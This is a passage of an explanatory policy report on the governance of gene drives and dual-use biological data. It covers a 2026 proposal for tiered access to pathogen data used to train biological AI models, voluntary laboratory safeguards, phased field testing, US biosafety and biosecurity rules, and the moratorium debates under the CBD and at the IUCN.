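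His ethical argument for openness, that people cannot opt out of a gene drive's effects, distinguishes the two fields less clearly, because nobody can opt out of a pandemic either. For viruses, he judged that the danger of disclosure outweighed that argument, and he relied on expert reviewers for some of the outside scrutiny.

Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, proposed a more general test. Scientists should look for hazards before they start, consider how much the information would help good and bad actors, and disclose it in the way that most disadvantages the bad ones. In one of their cases, a California laboratory reported a new botulinum toxin in 2013 but withheld its genetic sequence because no antitoxin was then known to work against the toxin. Later tests showed that an existing antitoxin did work, which removed the main reason for secrecy.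 Bird flu was a harder case because the details that might help an attacker were also supposed to help laboratories prepare a defence.

### The 2026 proposal to restrict pathogen data

In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) proposed a new form of selective sharing for the data used to train biological AI models, which learn from DNA and protein sequences much as chatbots learn from text. Some developers have voluntarily left virus data out of training, and their models then performed worse on tasks involving viruses. But if the data is public, someone else can further train an open-weight model on what its developer left out. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want to control the data before it reaches developers. They think this could work because computing and coding skills are widely available, while new biological data is expensive and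 takes expertise to produce.

The proposal covers only newly created data and sorts it into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) according to what an AI system could learn from it.

| Level | What the data could teach an AI system | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data | No restriction |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with a record of who uses the data |
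| BDL-2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as which species they infect | Users with verified identities |
| BDL-3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect people, such as how easily they spread | Approved uses, with secure computing |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than natural strains | Screening before access, with secure computing |

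Researchers would work with the most sensitive data in a "trusted research environment". Instead of downloading the data, they would send their code to it, and staff would check the results before releasing them. Health researchers already use such systems for patient records. This would provide some of the means of controlling access that the government lacked in 2012, although nobody has shown that it works for training large AI models.

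Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board of experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics to write the rules. Scientists would classify their own projects before collecting data, and institutional or regional committees would check the classifications by a fixed deadline. The board itself would review the most worrying kinds of experiments, and scientists could appeal to an independent body. If Congress were slow to act, NIH or similar agencies could issue temporary rules.

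Bloomfield and colleagues designed this process to address the failings of earlier American rules. Under those policies on dual-use research, scientists had to judge whether an experiment could be "reasonably anticipated" to produce something dangerous. This left non-experts to apply a vague standard and required foresight that scientists often lack. In 2001, for example, researchers working on pest control made an unexpected finding about mousepox that raised fears about smallpox vaccines. The proposed board would publish objective criteria, such as the family of virus and the type and quantity of data. These would be easier to apply, but they would cover an unexpected result only if it fell into a listed category. The draft definitions still use the phrase "reasonably anticipated", and Bloomfield and colleagues rely mostly on the board to replace it.

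They also object that NIH has overseen research it funds, and that its committees can take months to decide who may use human genetic data, with little chance of appeal. Finally, many rules have applied only to scientists or institutions with government funding. According to the Congressional Research Service, the federal government funded about 53% of American basic research and 39% of applied research in 2013. The new rules would apply to everyone, including private companies.

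### Objections from open science

More than 100 researchers had already called for controls on such data in connection with a conference for the 50th anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. Some press reports said the group backed this framework, but Bloomfield and colleagues say the group endorsed data controls in general, and that they themselves devised the levels to help design those controls.

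The general objection to restricting data is that open data speeds up discovery and lets other scientists check results. Bloomfield and colleagues agree that it has these benefits, and they would leave almost all biological data open. Jassi Pannu, a co-author, told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that legitimate researchers should keep their access, but that nobody should post the most dangerous data where it is impossible to track who downloads it. This addresses the concern about secrecy better than the concern about delay, because a small laboratory might have to wait for approval and pay to use a secure system. The proposal therefore includes deadlines and public money to build such a system.

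Delay would matter most in an outbreak. In *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a University of Virginia writer who admires the proposal pointed out that vaccine developers were using openly shared data before WHO declared a pandemic. Much of the early research on how the virus infected cells and evaded antibodies might have fallen into the upper levels. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions for a significant, ongoing outbreak, but in January 2020 a panel would have had to decide whether COVID-19 qualified before anybody knew how far it would spread. An automatic exemption for new human diseases would be faster, but a panel that later reversed it could not recall data people had already downloaded.

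More basically, the proposal may restrict the wrong data. It puts the tightest controls on data that links a virus's genes to its behaviour, assuming that AI systems cannot easily learn those links from sequences alone. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict how well viruses will thrive using only sequences, and that the control levels will need revising if this approach proves powerful enough. Since the proposal leaves existing public data alone, it would have little effect on a model that could learn enough from sequences already published.

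The proposal would also need other countries to adopt similar rules, because data that one government restricts could appear on a server in another country. American politics may be an obstacle too. Axios noted that the Trump administration was pushing for rapid AI development and planned to train systems on huge scientific datasets.

In reply to advocates of openness, Bloomfield and colleagues argue that controlling data could make AI models safer to publish. If outsiders cannot get the data needed to restore a dangerous ability, a developer has less reason to withhold the weights. But this depends on keeping the data secure for as long as people use the models. If the data leaked, anyone who had downloaded a model could train it on that data, and the developer could not take the model back.

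## What safeguards and tiered oversight did the field adopt instead?

Gene drive researchers agreed on precautions for handling the organisms but left information about them mostly unrestricted. In 2015, 27 scientists recommended laboratory safeguards. In 2016, a National Academies committee outlined a process for testing drives in phases, and funders and field researchers made further commitments in 2017 and 2020. These measures were all voluntary. Since 2024, American institutions that receive government research funding have had to follow laboratory rules written for gene drives, but a much stricter federal policy on dangerous biology, issued in 2026, mostly excludes drives.

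### Voluntary commitments

*Science* published the laboratory statement on 30 July 2015, seven months after Gantz and Bier saw their yellow flies. Bier led the group with Esvelt, who had thought the fly experiment's precautions inadequate. The byline has 27 names, the number BioCentury's *Drive safely* (2015) gives, although *Safeguarding Gene Drives*, a press release from Esvelt's own Wyss Institute, gives 26. The signatories include Church, Burt, Gantz and Anthony James, and the Wyss Institute said that every major group known to be working on gene drives was represented.

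The signatories wanted biosafety authorities to assess the risk of escape before any gene drive work began, and to share the assessment. They asked laboratories to combine at least two stringent forms of confinement whenever possible. One might be physical, such as a secure insect room, and another geographical, such as working where the species has no wild population. Researchers could also design a drive so that it would not spread by itself outside the laboratory. They also asked laboratories not to send each other living organisms whose drives could spread if the organisms escaped in transit, until formal guidelines existed.

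The signatories suggested sending DNA, or just the information needed to rebuild the drive, instead of live insects. The American government had done nearly the opposite with bird flu, when it tried to withhold the methods. Sending information makes sense if the main danger is an accident, because instructions can't escape and breed as insects can, but it does nothing to stop someone who wants to misuse a drive.

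The signatories asked for two forms of confinement because people make mistakes, and they argued that combining different safeguards multiplies the protection. If each of two barriers had a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and the failures were unrelated, the chance of both failing that year would be 0.01%. But the failures may well be related, since a badly run laboratory could mishandle both barriers at once. A laboratory unaware of the statement might use neither barrier.

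The signatories acknowledged that they disagreed about which types of precaution were needed, but they unanimously advised combining several. They made no specific recommendation on disclosure and called for further discussion of transparency and public involvement. Esvelt had hoped that researchers would share their plans, but the group did not recommend this, even though it included many of the people he would have had to persuade.

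The statement was not binding. A laboratory that ignored it risked disapproval from the colleagues who would review its papers and grant applications, and perhaps awkward questions from its own biosafety committee. The Wyss Institute put its safety procedures online for others to copy, which is some evidence that it followed the advice, but nobody seems to have published a check on whether other institutions did. The signatories meant their advice to be temporary, until national authorities wrote formal guidelines, which took nine years in the United States.

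Emerson and colleagues wrote the 2017 principles for a group of organisations that funded and supported gene drive research and could cut off a project's money. The group undertook to promote good science, safety, transparency, engagement with affected communities, and training and research capacity. The principles made prompt reporting of results and wide sharing of data the norm, which fell short of the advance disclosure that Esvelt wanted. Fil Randazzo, the Gates Foundation officer who had doubted that every idea could go up for public comment, co-wrote them.

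The principles committed only the organisations that signed them and set no penalty for breaking them. Researchers who depended on those organisations for grants had more reason to comply, because a dissatisfied funder could decline to renew their funding. But funders rarely explain publicly why they reject a project, so it is hard to tell whether any grant has ever depended on the principles.

By 2020 the researchers were thinking about field trials. *Scientists Set a Path for Field Trials of Gene Drive Organisms* (Aguilera, 2020) describes a set of "core commitments" that had just appeared in *Science*. The commitments had 44 authors, including ecologists, ethics and policy specialists, and people who build drives. The twelve commitments fall under four headings: fair partnership and transparency, the product's safety and effectiveness, regulatory evaluation of risks and benefits, and monitoring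 and mitigation.

The authors were not the people most likely to run or host the first trials. One of them, Cinnamon Bloss, acknowledged that they represented "a largely North American viewpoint" and that countries more likely to serve as trial sites had to join the conversation. Burt, who led Target Malaria, and Anthony James had signed the 2015 statement, but neither was an author in 2020. The authors planned a page where other supporters could sign.

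Like the earlier documents, the commitments had no formal penalty. A team that broke them would presumably lose standing with its colleagues and with the communities it needed to persuade. There will be little evidence of compliance until a team is close to a trial and keeping the commitments would delay it.

### Testing a drive in phases

The National Academies' *Gene Drives on the Horizon* (2016) recommended tiered oversight, in which review becomes stricter as a project's risks rise or as it moves from the laboratory to the field. The committee adapted a pathway that WHO had published in 2014 for testing genetically modified mosquitoes. Its *Summary* (2018) said the possible benefits of gene drives justified laboratory work and highly controlled field trials, but not yet an environmental release.

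In phase 0, a team that hopes to suppress a malaria mosquito with a self-spreading drive, for example, writes a plan that states its goals, the confinement it will use and what would count as success. Setting targets this early matters because nobody yet has results to defend. The committee gave a hypothetical set of targets. More than 95% of the target species would have to take up the drive, and the population would have to fall by more than 60%, with an effect within a year of release. Crossbreeding with neighbouring species would have to stay below 1% over ten generations, and the method could cost no more than the existing one. The team discusses its plan with regulators, funders and its local biosafety committee.

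In phase 1, the team works in laboratories and small cages. Before moving on, it must show that the drive behaves predictably across generations and that the modified mosquitoes survive and breed as intended. It must also study how to limit the harm if some escape, including how to reverse the drive. If resistant mosquitoes appear and the drive stalls at 80%, short of the project's target, the team goes back to redesign the drive. The committee expected some projects to repeat a phase and built such loops into the pathway.

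In Phase 2, the team moves the mosquitoes outdoors, but only where they cannot easily spread, such as in a large screened enclosure or on an isolated island. The team needs permission from regulators and has to involve the local community. It checks whether the mosquitoes behave as they did in the laboratory and whether they harm other species. It also needs a way to end the trial, perhaps with traps or insecticide, and has to know beforehand whether the mosquitoes are resistant to any insecticide it plans to use.

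In phase 3, the team makes a series of open releases and measures whether fewer people catch malaria and how the rest of the ecosystem responds. Other countries can use the results to decide whether they want the mosquitoes. Phase 4 is long-term monitoring to see whether the benefit lasts and whether the mosquitoes or their surroundings change. The committee acknowledged that monitoring would be expensive and difficult, particularly in poorer countries, where most malaria occurs.

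The pathway does not set the standard an actual mosquito must meet. The committee gave its figures only as an example, and the right ones depend on the species, the place and what people there will accept. Four years later, in *Toward the definition of efficacy and safety criteria*, James, Marshall and colleagues (2020) were still working out what a gene drive mosquito should achieve before a field test.

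### Off ramps and barricades

Gregory Kaebnick, an ethicist who had served on the committee, defended this approach with seven co-authors in *Science* in November 2016. In *Technology Governance*, Kaebnick, Heitman and colleagues argued that precaution is compatible with support for science, in reply to critics who often describe it as panic about unproven risks. They wrote that advocates of precaution often see its essential feature as more evaluation before anyone uses a technology, which raises the burden of proof on those who expect the technology to do good.

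The Hastings Center's *"Off Ramps Rather than Barricades" in Governance of Emerging Technologies* explains that the field preferred "targeted but meaningful measures" to halting all research until strict global oversight existed. Each measure would address a particular concern, such as unwanted changes to the organism's genome or to an ecosystem. Researchers could continue towards a possible environmental release, with checkpoints and "off ramps" along the way.

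Their best argument is that a general halt would also stop the cage experiments that could show whether a drive is safe. But someone has to be willing to stop a project, which is difficult by phase 3, when its funders have spent years and millions of dollars on it and the communities involved may expect results. The committee warned that people might call for a release in a perceived crisis, before anyone understood the ecological effects. Targets fixed in phase 0 offer some protection, provided that nobody revises them when a project fails to meet them.

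It may also be impossible to stop a self-sustaining drive after its first open release. GeneConvene's *How will mosquitoes with gene drive be tested?* suggests that testing such a drive is more realistically seen as a continuum of expanding releases than as separate phases. Connolly's *Considerations for first field trials*, a presentation for Target Malaria, quotes 2021 WHO guidance that makes the same point. WHO compared the process to releasing a foreign insect to control a pest, since that insect is also expected to spread and persist.

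A team can kill every mosquito in an enclosure and start again, but a self-sustaining drive released in open country may keep spreading even if the team releases no more mosquitoes. The most important checkpoint therefore comes before the first open release, when regulators must decide without the ecological evidence that only an open release could provide. Enclosures, islands and computer models can reduce the uncertainty. Testing a self-limiting drive first can also help, although it reveals less about a drive intended to persist. At this checkpoint, the option to stop a project differs little from a ban, because the authority must either allow the release or refuse it.

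The National Academies committee also found that in 2016 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Department of Agriculture and Environmental Protection Agency had no clear division of responsibility for gene drives. A modified mouse might count as carrying an animal drug, as a plant pest or as a pesticide, depending on which law officials applied. The company Oxitec had already faced this problem with a modified mosquito that did not use a gene drive. Officials took years to agree that the FDA would lead, and by then Oxitec had begun trials in South America and the Caribbean.

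The existing rules were also designed for modified organisms that should not persist in the environment after a field trial, but many gene drives are meant to persist. The committee recommended that the government clarify who was responsible and require an ecological risk assessment before any field test. As of May 2016, nobody had completed one for a gene drive organism. Many trials would take place outside the United States, where American rules have limited reach and countries rely on their own laws and international risk-assessment guidance.

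None of these safeguards required secrecy. The committee wanted funders to set up open online repositories of gene drive data and standard procedures, partly to give people assessing the risks more information. Unpublished results make it harder for a regulator to decide whether caged mosquitoes are ready for release.

### Rules based on lists and rules based on function

Phased testing is designed for teams that want to do things properly, but security rules have to account for people who might not. In 2014, Oye, Esvelt and their co-authors pointed out that American security rules did not cover gene drives. Under the dual-use policies, a project needed special review only if it involved one of 15 listed dangerous agents and toxins and also fell into one of seven categories of experiment, such as making an agent easier to transmit. A gene drive in a mosquito, a mouse or a weed usually involved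 no listed agent, so it did not need this review, however much damage it might do.

Oye and his colleagues proposed defining the risk by function. Reviewers would ask whether an organism could affect a biological component whose loss would harm people or another species of interest, regardless of whether the organism was a virus or a fly, or whether it was on a list.

The National Academies committee found the idea useful because it drew attention to a drive's purpose and where people would use it. The committee thought the existing policy might cover a few drives, such as one that made mosquitoes better at transmitting a disease. It considered such malicious use technically very difficult and less attractive than other ways of causing harm. But it concluded that local biosafety committees were "not equipped" to examine wilful misuse, and recommended regular reviews of how people might misuse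 gene drive research.

A list is easy to apply, but a functional rule can cover hazards that the list's writers did not foresee. Applying such a rule takes more judgement and leads to more disagreement between reviewers. Read literally, Oye's definition might also cover much ordinary pest control, since many methods of killing insects affect something that another species needs. The definition would need a threshold for how likely or serious the harm must be.

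Oye's group objected to a list that was too narrow, and Bloomfield and colleagues objected to a standard that was too vague. Both objections seem justified. A rule can partly address both by naming a broad category of research and having reviewers judge what each project could do. The United States eventually did this for laboratory gene drive experiments, but not in its security rules.

### American rules since 2024

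The United States has taken three relevant steps since 2024. Only the first was written with gene drives in mind, and none prohibits researchers from publishing a gene drive design.

| Measure | Gene drives | Private funding | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH guidelines, as amended from September 2024 | Covered in laboratories, but not in the field | Covered at institutions that receive NIH money | Not covered |
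| Executive Order 14292, May 2025 | Not a target; the order concerns dangerous agents and pathogens | Asks for a strategy | No limit on papers |
| Policy on high-risk research, July 2026 | Not named; covered only if the work meets the policy's definitions | Institutions with federal funding must check and report it; others are encouraged to | Encourages stricter review by journals; grants may carry conditions |

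NIH based its 2024 amendments on the work of an advisory group. NIH's *NExTRAC Gene Drives Final Report* lists Oye as a member and two of Kaebnick's co-authors, James Collins and Jason Delborne, as ad hoc members. The notice in the Federal Register (2024) put the changes into effect on 30 September 2024 and defines a gene drive by its effect on inheritance.

Gene drive experiments must now take place at Biosafety Level 2 or higher, the second of four levels of laboratory containment. NIH exempts none of them, even those in yeast strains that researchers can otherwise use with little oversight, though a laboratory can ask permission to use a lower level. The institution must appoint a biosafety officer, and the committee reviewing the work must have suitable expertise, from outside if necessary. The National Academies warned in 2016 that many committees lacked such expertise.

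Reviewers have to consider what the genetic construct does and what could happen if it escaped. They should also ask whether a construct that nobody designed as a drive might behave like one. This addresses Esvelt's fear of a careless scientist who doesn't see the danger, as long as the scientist's institution has a review committee.

The NIH guidelines cover only contained research, because NIH says it does not currently support field releases. They apply to all research at institutions that receive NIH funding, including privately funded projects, but not to companies that take no federal money. An institution that breaks them can lose its funding. Outsiders may also be able to check compliance more easily now. According to the University of Maine (2025), NIH requires institutions to post the approved minutes of biosafety committee meetings held since June 2025. These minutes may show that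 a committee reviewed a gene drive experiment before it began. That is a small step towards the advance disclosure Esvelt wanted, though a line in the minutes gives much less detail than a research plan.

These rules may change. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed a new biosafety policy that would replace the guidelines, and the agency took comments until 19 October. An NIH (2026) timetable scheduled the final version for that autumn. The 2024 requirements for gene drives will survive only if NIH carries them over.

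Security policy developed separately. The government's 2024 update to its dual-use rules was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025). It cut off federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", broadly work that makes a biological agent more harmful, and called for a replacement policy within 120 days. In September, Reason (2025) reported that the deadline had passed without one.

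The White House approved the replacement on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late, and released it eight days later. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes it as a shift from a limited list of pathogens to the possible consequences of the research. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for work with a biological agent if the work has a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making an agent spread more easily and making a population more susceptible to it. Serious harm can include harm to the environment or agriculture.

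The policy's test sounds like what Oye and his colleagues had asked for, but it applies only to biological agents, which the policy defines as harmful microorganisms, infectious material and their components. A mosquito is none of these. A drive passes from parent to offspring without infecting anyone, so it probably isn't a "transmissible" composition of biological matter either, since the definition uses that phrase for a kind of infectious material. An ordinary drive to suppress mosquitoes therefore seems to fall outside the policy, while one that made them better at spreading the malaria parasite could fall within it. The government has dropped its list of 15 agents and toxins without closing most of the gap that Oye's group found.

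Where the policy does apply, a researcher or institution that breaks it can lose current federal funding and become ineligible for more for up to five years. Institutions certify their applications under penalty of law. A single independent body will review borderline projects for all federal agencies, and it may audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which researchers say their work is not dangerous. The voluntary gene drive commitments have no comparable penalties or oversight.

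Private research remains the largest exception. Lathrop GPM's *Trump Executive Order Restricts Funding for Dangerous Gain of Function Research* notes that the 2025 order asked for a strategy to govern, limit and track research that receives no federal funding. Under the 2026 policy, an institution that receives federal money for life sciences must also look for dangerous work among its privately funded projects and report it annually. The government only "strongly encouraged" institutions with no federal funding to do the same, and warned that refusing could count against them if they later sought it. It acknowledged that stopping such research everywhere would take new legislation, because, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity*, the only overarching federal law in this area with enforceable penalties covers a set of listed agents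 and toxins.

The policy suggests that journals consider special procedures for potentially dangerous research and that editors could review such papers more strictly, but it requires neither. ASPR (2026), the federal office for health emergencies, wrote that the policy was "not intended to impede" researchers from conducting or publishing basic or applied work. Funders can still limit what researchers share. The policy counts an information hazard as a possible harm to society, and a researcher's plan for reducing risk can include limits on sharing information, which then become a condition of the grant. A scientist who accepts the money may therefore accept these limits before doing the experiment, whereas the bird flu researchers received their request after they had submitted their papers.

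The policy also largely exempts research done only on computers. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that the policy does not ban the use of AI in hazardous biological projects. Researchers may develop software or design new biological agents on a computer unless the work involves a foreign institution, person or country of concern. The policy applies once someone proposes to use federal money to turn a dangerous design into an organism.

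## What did the moratorium campaigns ask for, and what did they get?

Campaign groups asked for a worldwide moratorium on gene drives, but no international body has agreed to one. Most international talks on gene drives take place under a UN treaty, the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD). Instead of a moratorium, its member governments adopted conditions for environmental releases in 2018 and voluntary guidance on assessing the risks in 2024. In October 2025, a proposed pause in the genetic engineering of wild species narrowly failed at the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members include governments and campaign groups. None of these proposals included limits on what scientists could publish.

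| Attempt | Proposal | Point of control | How members decide | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBD, 2016 | Moratorium on developing and releasing gene drives | Research and environmental release | Consensus | A request for precaution with "some" gene drive organisms |
| CBD, 2018 | Moratorium | Environmental release | Consensus | Conditions for release, but no ban |
| CBD's biosafety protocol, 2024 | Guidance on assessing the risks of gene drives | Environmental release | Consensus | Adopted as voluntary guidance |
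| IUCN, 2025 (Motion 133) | Pause in genetically engineering wild species | Research and environmental release | Majority vote | Defeated, reportedly by one vote |
| IUCN, 2025 (Motion 87) | Case-by-case evaluation | Use in conservation | Majority vote | Adopted with 88% support |
| CBD, 2026 | Precaution and a new expert group on synthetic biology | Research, environmental release and use | Consensus | Decision adopted in October after an August draft left both points open |

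### The 2016 call for a moratorium

Campaigners took gene drives to this treaty because, according to the International Civil Society Working Group on Synthetic Biology's *Synthetic Biology and the CBD* (2016), it was the only international body addressing the governance of synthetic biology, the wider field of engineering organisms that includes gene drives. They had also made progress there in 2014, when, according to ETC Group's *SynBio industry's wild west days are numbered*, 194 countries unanimously urged governments to regulate synthetic biology.

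More than 170 organisations called for a moratorium on the development and release of gene drives before the members met in Cancún in December 2016. GMWatch's *Four steps forward, one leap back on global governance of synthetic biology* (2016), which reprints a press release from the campaign organisation ETC Group, gives their reason as the potential for unpredictable and possibly uncontrollable effects on wildlife and ecosystems. A halt to development would have applied to laboratory research, and all engineered drives were still in laboratories at the time.

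The Convention's members adopt decisions by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. Negotiators put square brackets around words they have not agreed on. In the Cancún draft of 13 December, CBD's *Biología sintética* (2016), there were brackets around the paragraph that came closest to what the campaigners wanted. That paragraph cited possible irreversible harm and urged governments to take a precautionary approach to releases until someone had thoroughly assessed the ecological and socio-economic risks. It urged the same approach to making drives in laboratories until specific containment rules existed. It also asked governments to inform any other government whose wildlife a drive might affect, and to obtain its consent before approving a release.

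There were two much shorter alternatives to this paragraph. One said only that the 2014 request also applied to modified organisms containing gene drives. The CBD members chose a weaker version of that sentence, which says the request "can also apply to some" of these organisms. They left out the containment rules and the consent of neighbouring governments.

ETC Group still counted the mention of gene drives as a success, because Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Brazil had opposed any mention. But it was angry that governments had closed down an expert group that could have written guidance on assessing the risks of gene drives. Ricarda Steinbrecher, who represented the Federation of German Scientists, said such guidance was "very much needed".

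### The 2018 conditions

A plan to release genetically modified mosquitoes in Burkina Faso prompted another moratorium proposal in 2018, although these mosquitoes had no gene drive. More than a hundred scientists signed an open letter against the proposal. The Convention's members met that November in Sharm El-Sheikh, Egypt. The day before the meeting ended, IP-Watch (2018) reported that they still lacked consensus on synthetic biology, particularly on whether to single out gene editing.

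The decision they reached on 29 November, known as 14/19, is the most detailed international text on releasing gene drives. In it, the CBD members called on governments to take a precautionary approach and to consider introducing gene drive organisms into the environment, even for an experiment, only when three conditions hold:

- Somebody has carried out a scientifically sound risk assessment for that particular case.
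- Measures are in place to avoid or minimise harm, as appropriate.
- Where appropriate, the government or project has "sought or obtained" the consent, or the approval and involvement, of indigenous peoples and local communities who may be affected.

The third condition is weaker than it looks. It applies only "where appropriate" and in line with national circumstances and law. The wording "sought or obtained" arguably allows a government to ask a community for consent, be refused and still claim to have met the condition. Unlike the draft paragraph from Cancún, it also gives neighbouring countries no say.

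Both sides claimed success. Grens reported in *No Ban on Gene Drives* that some people saw the result as permission to pursue releases and others saw it as a restriction. Jim Thomas of ETC Group said, "It's not a formal moratorium, but it gets pretty close." He also said that the text mentioned only the risks of gene drives and not the benefits, but one paragraph asks governments to share assessments of both the potential benefits and the potential harms of synthetic biology, including particular uses of gene drives.

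The two readings are compatible because they concern different projects. Like a moratorium, the decision advises governments against a release if a team has not assessed the risks of its mosquitoes, but it leaves them free to approve a release if the team has met all three conditions. Nobody had a drive ready for the wild in 2018, so the choice between conditions and a moratorium on releases made little immediate difference. The campaigners did not get a moratorium on development, which would have made a large immediate difference.

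### Voluntary guidance in 2024

The 2018 decision said that specific guidance on gene drives might be useful for risk assessment. In 2024, governments adopted some under the Cartagena Protocol, a supplementary agreement to the Convention that deals with genetically modified organisms. Campaigners therefore got the guidance they had wanted in 2016, but in a form that pleased their opponents. The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research, which supports the research, called it balanced and helpful in its *Outcome Statement* (2024). The network particularly liked that assessors can consider benefits, including any reduction in disease, as well as risks.

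The guidance could help a regulator carry out the assessment that the 2018 decision calls for, but it is voluntary, so it does little to make an unwilling regulator do so.

Truthdig's *Conservationists Endorse the Age of Synthetic Biology* reported that critics considered the guidance "hollowed out". The critics may have been describing a separate decision taken at the same talks, about monitoring new developments in synthetic biology. Sirinathsinghji and Lim (2024) used the phrase for that decision in *COP16*, an article for the campaigning organisation Third World Network.

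That decision was a clearer defeat for the campaigners. In 2022, governments had set up a broad monitoring process, and its expert group had examined five subjects, including gene drives against disease-carrying and invasive species. The group proposed several precautionary policies and asked for deeper assessments. Sirinathsinghji and Lim report that governments dropped this request after strong opposition, mostly from countries with biotechnology interests. A new expert group continued the work on a smaller scale, while governments turned to helping developing countries acquire and use the technology.

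### The vote at the conservation union

In Abu Dhabi in October 2025, IUCN members voted on two motions. Motion 133 was a call for a moratorium on genetically engineering wild species, which its supporters described as a "precautionary pause". Motion 87 was a proposal for a policy of judging each use of synthetic biology in conservation separately. Members rejected the moratorium and then adopted the policy with 88% support.

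Truthdig reported that Motion 133 failed by one vote. The article is unreliable on some points (it wrongly says New Zealand already uses gene drives against possums), but a group on the winning side also described the vote as close. *Innovation Wins* (2025), by Revive & Restore, a conservation group that funds genetic research, said members had "narrowly" defeated the motion.

Many members must have been willing to accept either policy. If close to half of them wanted the pause, and the same members voted on both motions, at least 38% voted for both, or about three-quarters of those who wanted the pause. Some presumably saw case-by-case review as the best protection left after the pause failed, so the 88% does not measure enthusiasm for engineering wild species. Revive & Restore partly credited preparation for the support. Motion 87 took four years to draft, with a citizens' assembly and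 two rounds of review that produced more than 800 comments.

IUCN policies do not bind governments, but they can influence other negotiations. In August 2026, the Convention's scientific advisers adopted a draft on synthetic biology that listed the new IUCN policy among the documents countries could consult.

### Precaution against malaria deaths

People who wanted a pause argued mainly that a drive may be impossible to recall. After the IUCN vote, more than 100 scientists and policy experts said in an open letter that no robust framework could guarantee that releasing genetic biotechnologies would not cause ecological harm. That is a very high standard, and no framework could meet it for insecticides either, although people can at least stop spraying them.

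Opponents argued that people and species would die during a pause. Susan Lieberman of the Wildlife Conservation Society, who voted against Motion 133, said a blanket pause would rule out tools that might protect people as well as animals. In June 2025, an expert quoted in the Kenyan newspaper The Star (2025) pointed to malaria's death toll and to signs that existing tools were starting to fail. The experts the newspaper interviewed wanted a legal route for gene drive mosquitoes, with phased releases and strong safeguards.

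The number of deaths a pause would cause depends on what it stops and when. A moratorium on releases would cause few deaths while no drive is ready, unless it deters funders from paying to develop one. The 2016 campaign also asked for a halt to development, which could have begun delaying a malaria drive immediately. That halt would also have delayed the cage experiments whose results governments would need to consult before lifting it.

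A moratorium is legally easier to reverse than a release, but it may not be politically easier. If governments adopted a moratorium by consensus and needed another consensus to end it, a single country could keep it in force even after a safe and effective drive existed. Campaigners could avoid this by including an expiry date or stating exactly what evidence would end the moratorium. The draft paragraph from Cancún did some of this by tying precaution to risk assessments and containment rules, but it did not specify who would judge whether they were good enough.

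Case-by-case review works less well when a project affects people outside the approving authority's jurisdiction, as a mosquito that crosses borders would.

### From Nairobi to Yerevan

By 2026, governments were no longer arguing about a moratorium. The Convention's scientific advisory body approved a draft decision at a meeting in Nairobi that ended on 1 August. The main paragraphs of the draft, CBD's *Synthetic biology* (2026), did not mention gene drives. One sentence, entirely in brackets, offered a choice between "reminding" and "urging" governments to take a precautionary approach to research, environmental releases and use. Another bracketed paragraph would have created a new expert group, possibly to study AI and computational biology or conservation uses. An alternative said no such group was necessary.

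Sirinathsinghji and Lim (2026), in *CBD*, listed the positions on a new group. Egypt, South Africa and Tanzania spoke in favour, and the European Union, Japan, Mexico and others supported it in written statements. Argentina, Panama and Zimbabwe opposed it. Panama called the expert group a poor use of resources, and Argentina did not want new obligations. Australia and New Zealand also proposed ending the process.

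The organisations lobbying the governments disagreed about a plan to help developing countries with synthetic biology:

- The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research's *CBD SBSTTA 28 Position Paper on Synthetic Biology* (2026) wanted support for countries to research and apply the tools where these met national needs.
- Third World Network's *Assessment and regulatory capacity* (2026) wanted the plan to concentrate on assessment and regulation.
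- The International Indigenous Forum on Biodiversity, in a text proposed that July (IIFB (2026)), asked for continued work on the social, economic and cultural effects on indigenous peoples and local communities.
- Target Malaria's *CBD SBSTTA-28* emphasised science-based assessment of each case.

These positions were closer than those of 2016, since everyone accepted some form of assessment. They still differed on whether to fund first the people who can develop the technology or the people who can evaluate it. A country without evaluators might be unable to judge what foreign developers offered it, and a country without its own developers would still depend on foreign ones.

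The full conference met in Yerevan, Armenia, in October. On 31 October, CBD's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) announced nearly 50 decisions, including one on synthetic biology and one on assessing the risks of modified organisms. The announcement does not give their terms, including whether governments created the expert group or kept the sentence on precaution. Synthetic biology received little attention compared with the arguments over money, and the detailed list of outcomes in Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) has no entry for it.

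### What consensus does, and why the American absence matters

A consensus rule favours whatever is already in place. In 2016, a few countries could prevent a moratorium because none was in place. The same rule can protect what campaigners have already won. In 2024, some governments tried to end the monitoring of synthetic biology but had to accept a smaller version of it because others would not agree to end it.

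The rule also encourages vague wording. Negotiators can often add "where appropriate" to a sentence they cannot delete, and may accept "some" in a sentence they cannot strengthen so as not to lose it. *CBD-COP17* (Fernández, 2026) describes how the Armenian presidency in Yerevan held private consultations with ministers, presented compromise texts and declared them adopted when nobody objected. One compromise, in the conference's review of progress, dropped a proposed passage on reforming economic and financial systems. The method produces decisions, but the parts that would require somebody to change what they are doing are the most likely to be removed.

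By contrast, IUCN decides by vote, which is why it came within one vote of adopting a pause. Majority rule might still not have produced a moratorium under the Convention, because only governments can decide there, and many of them wanted the technology or at least did not want to rule it out.

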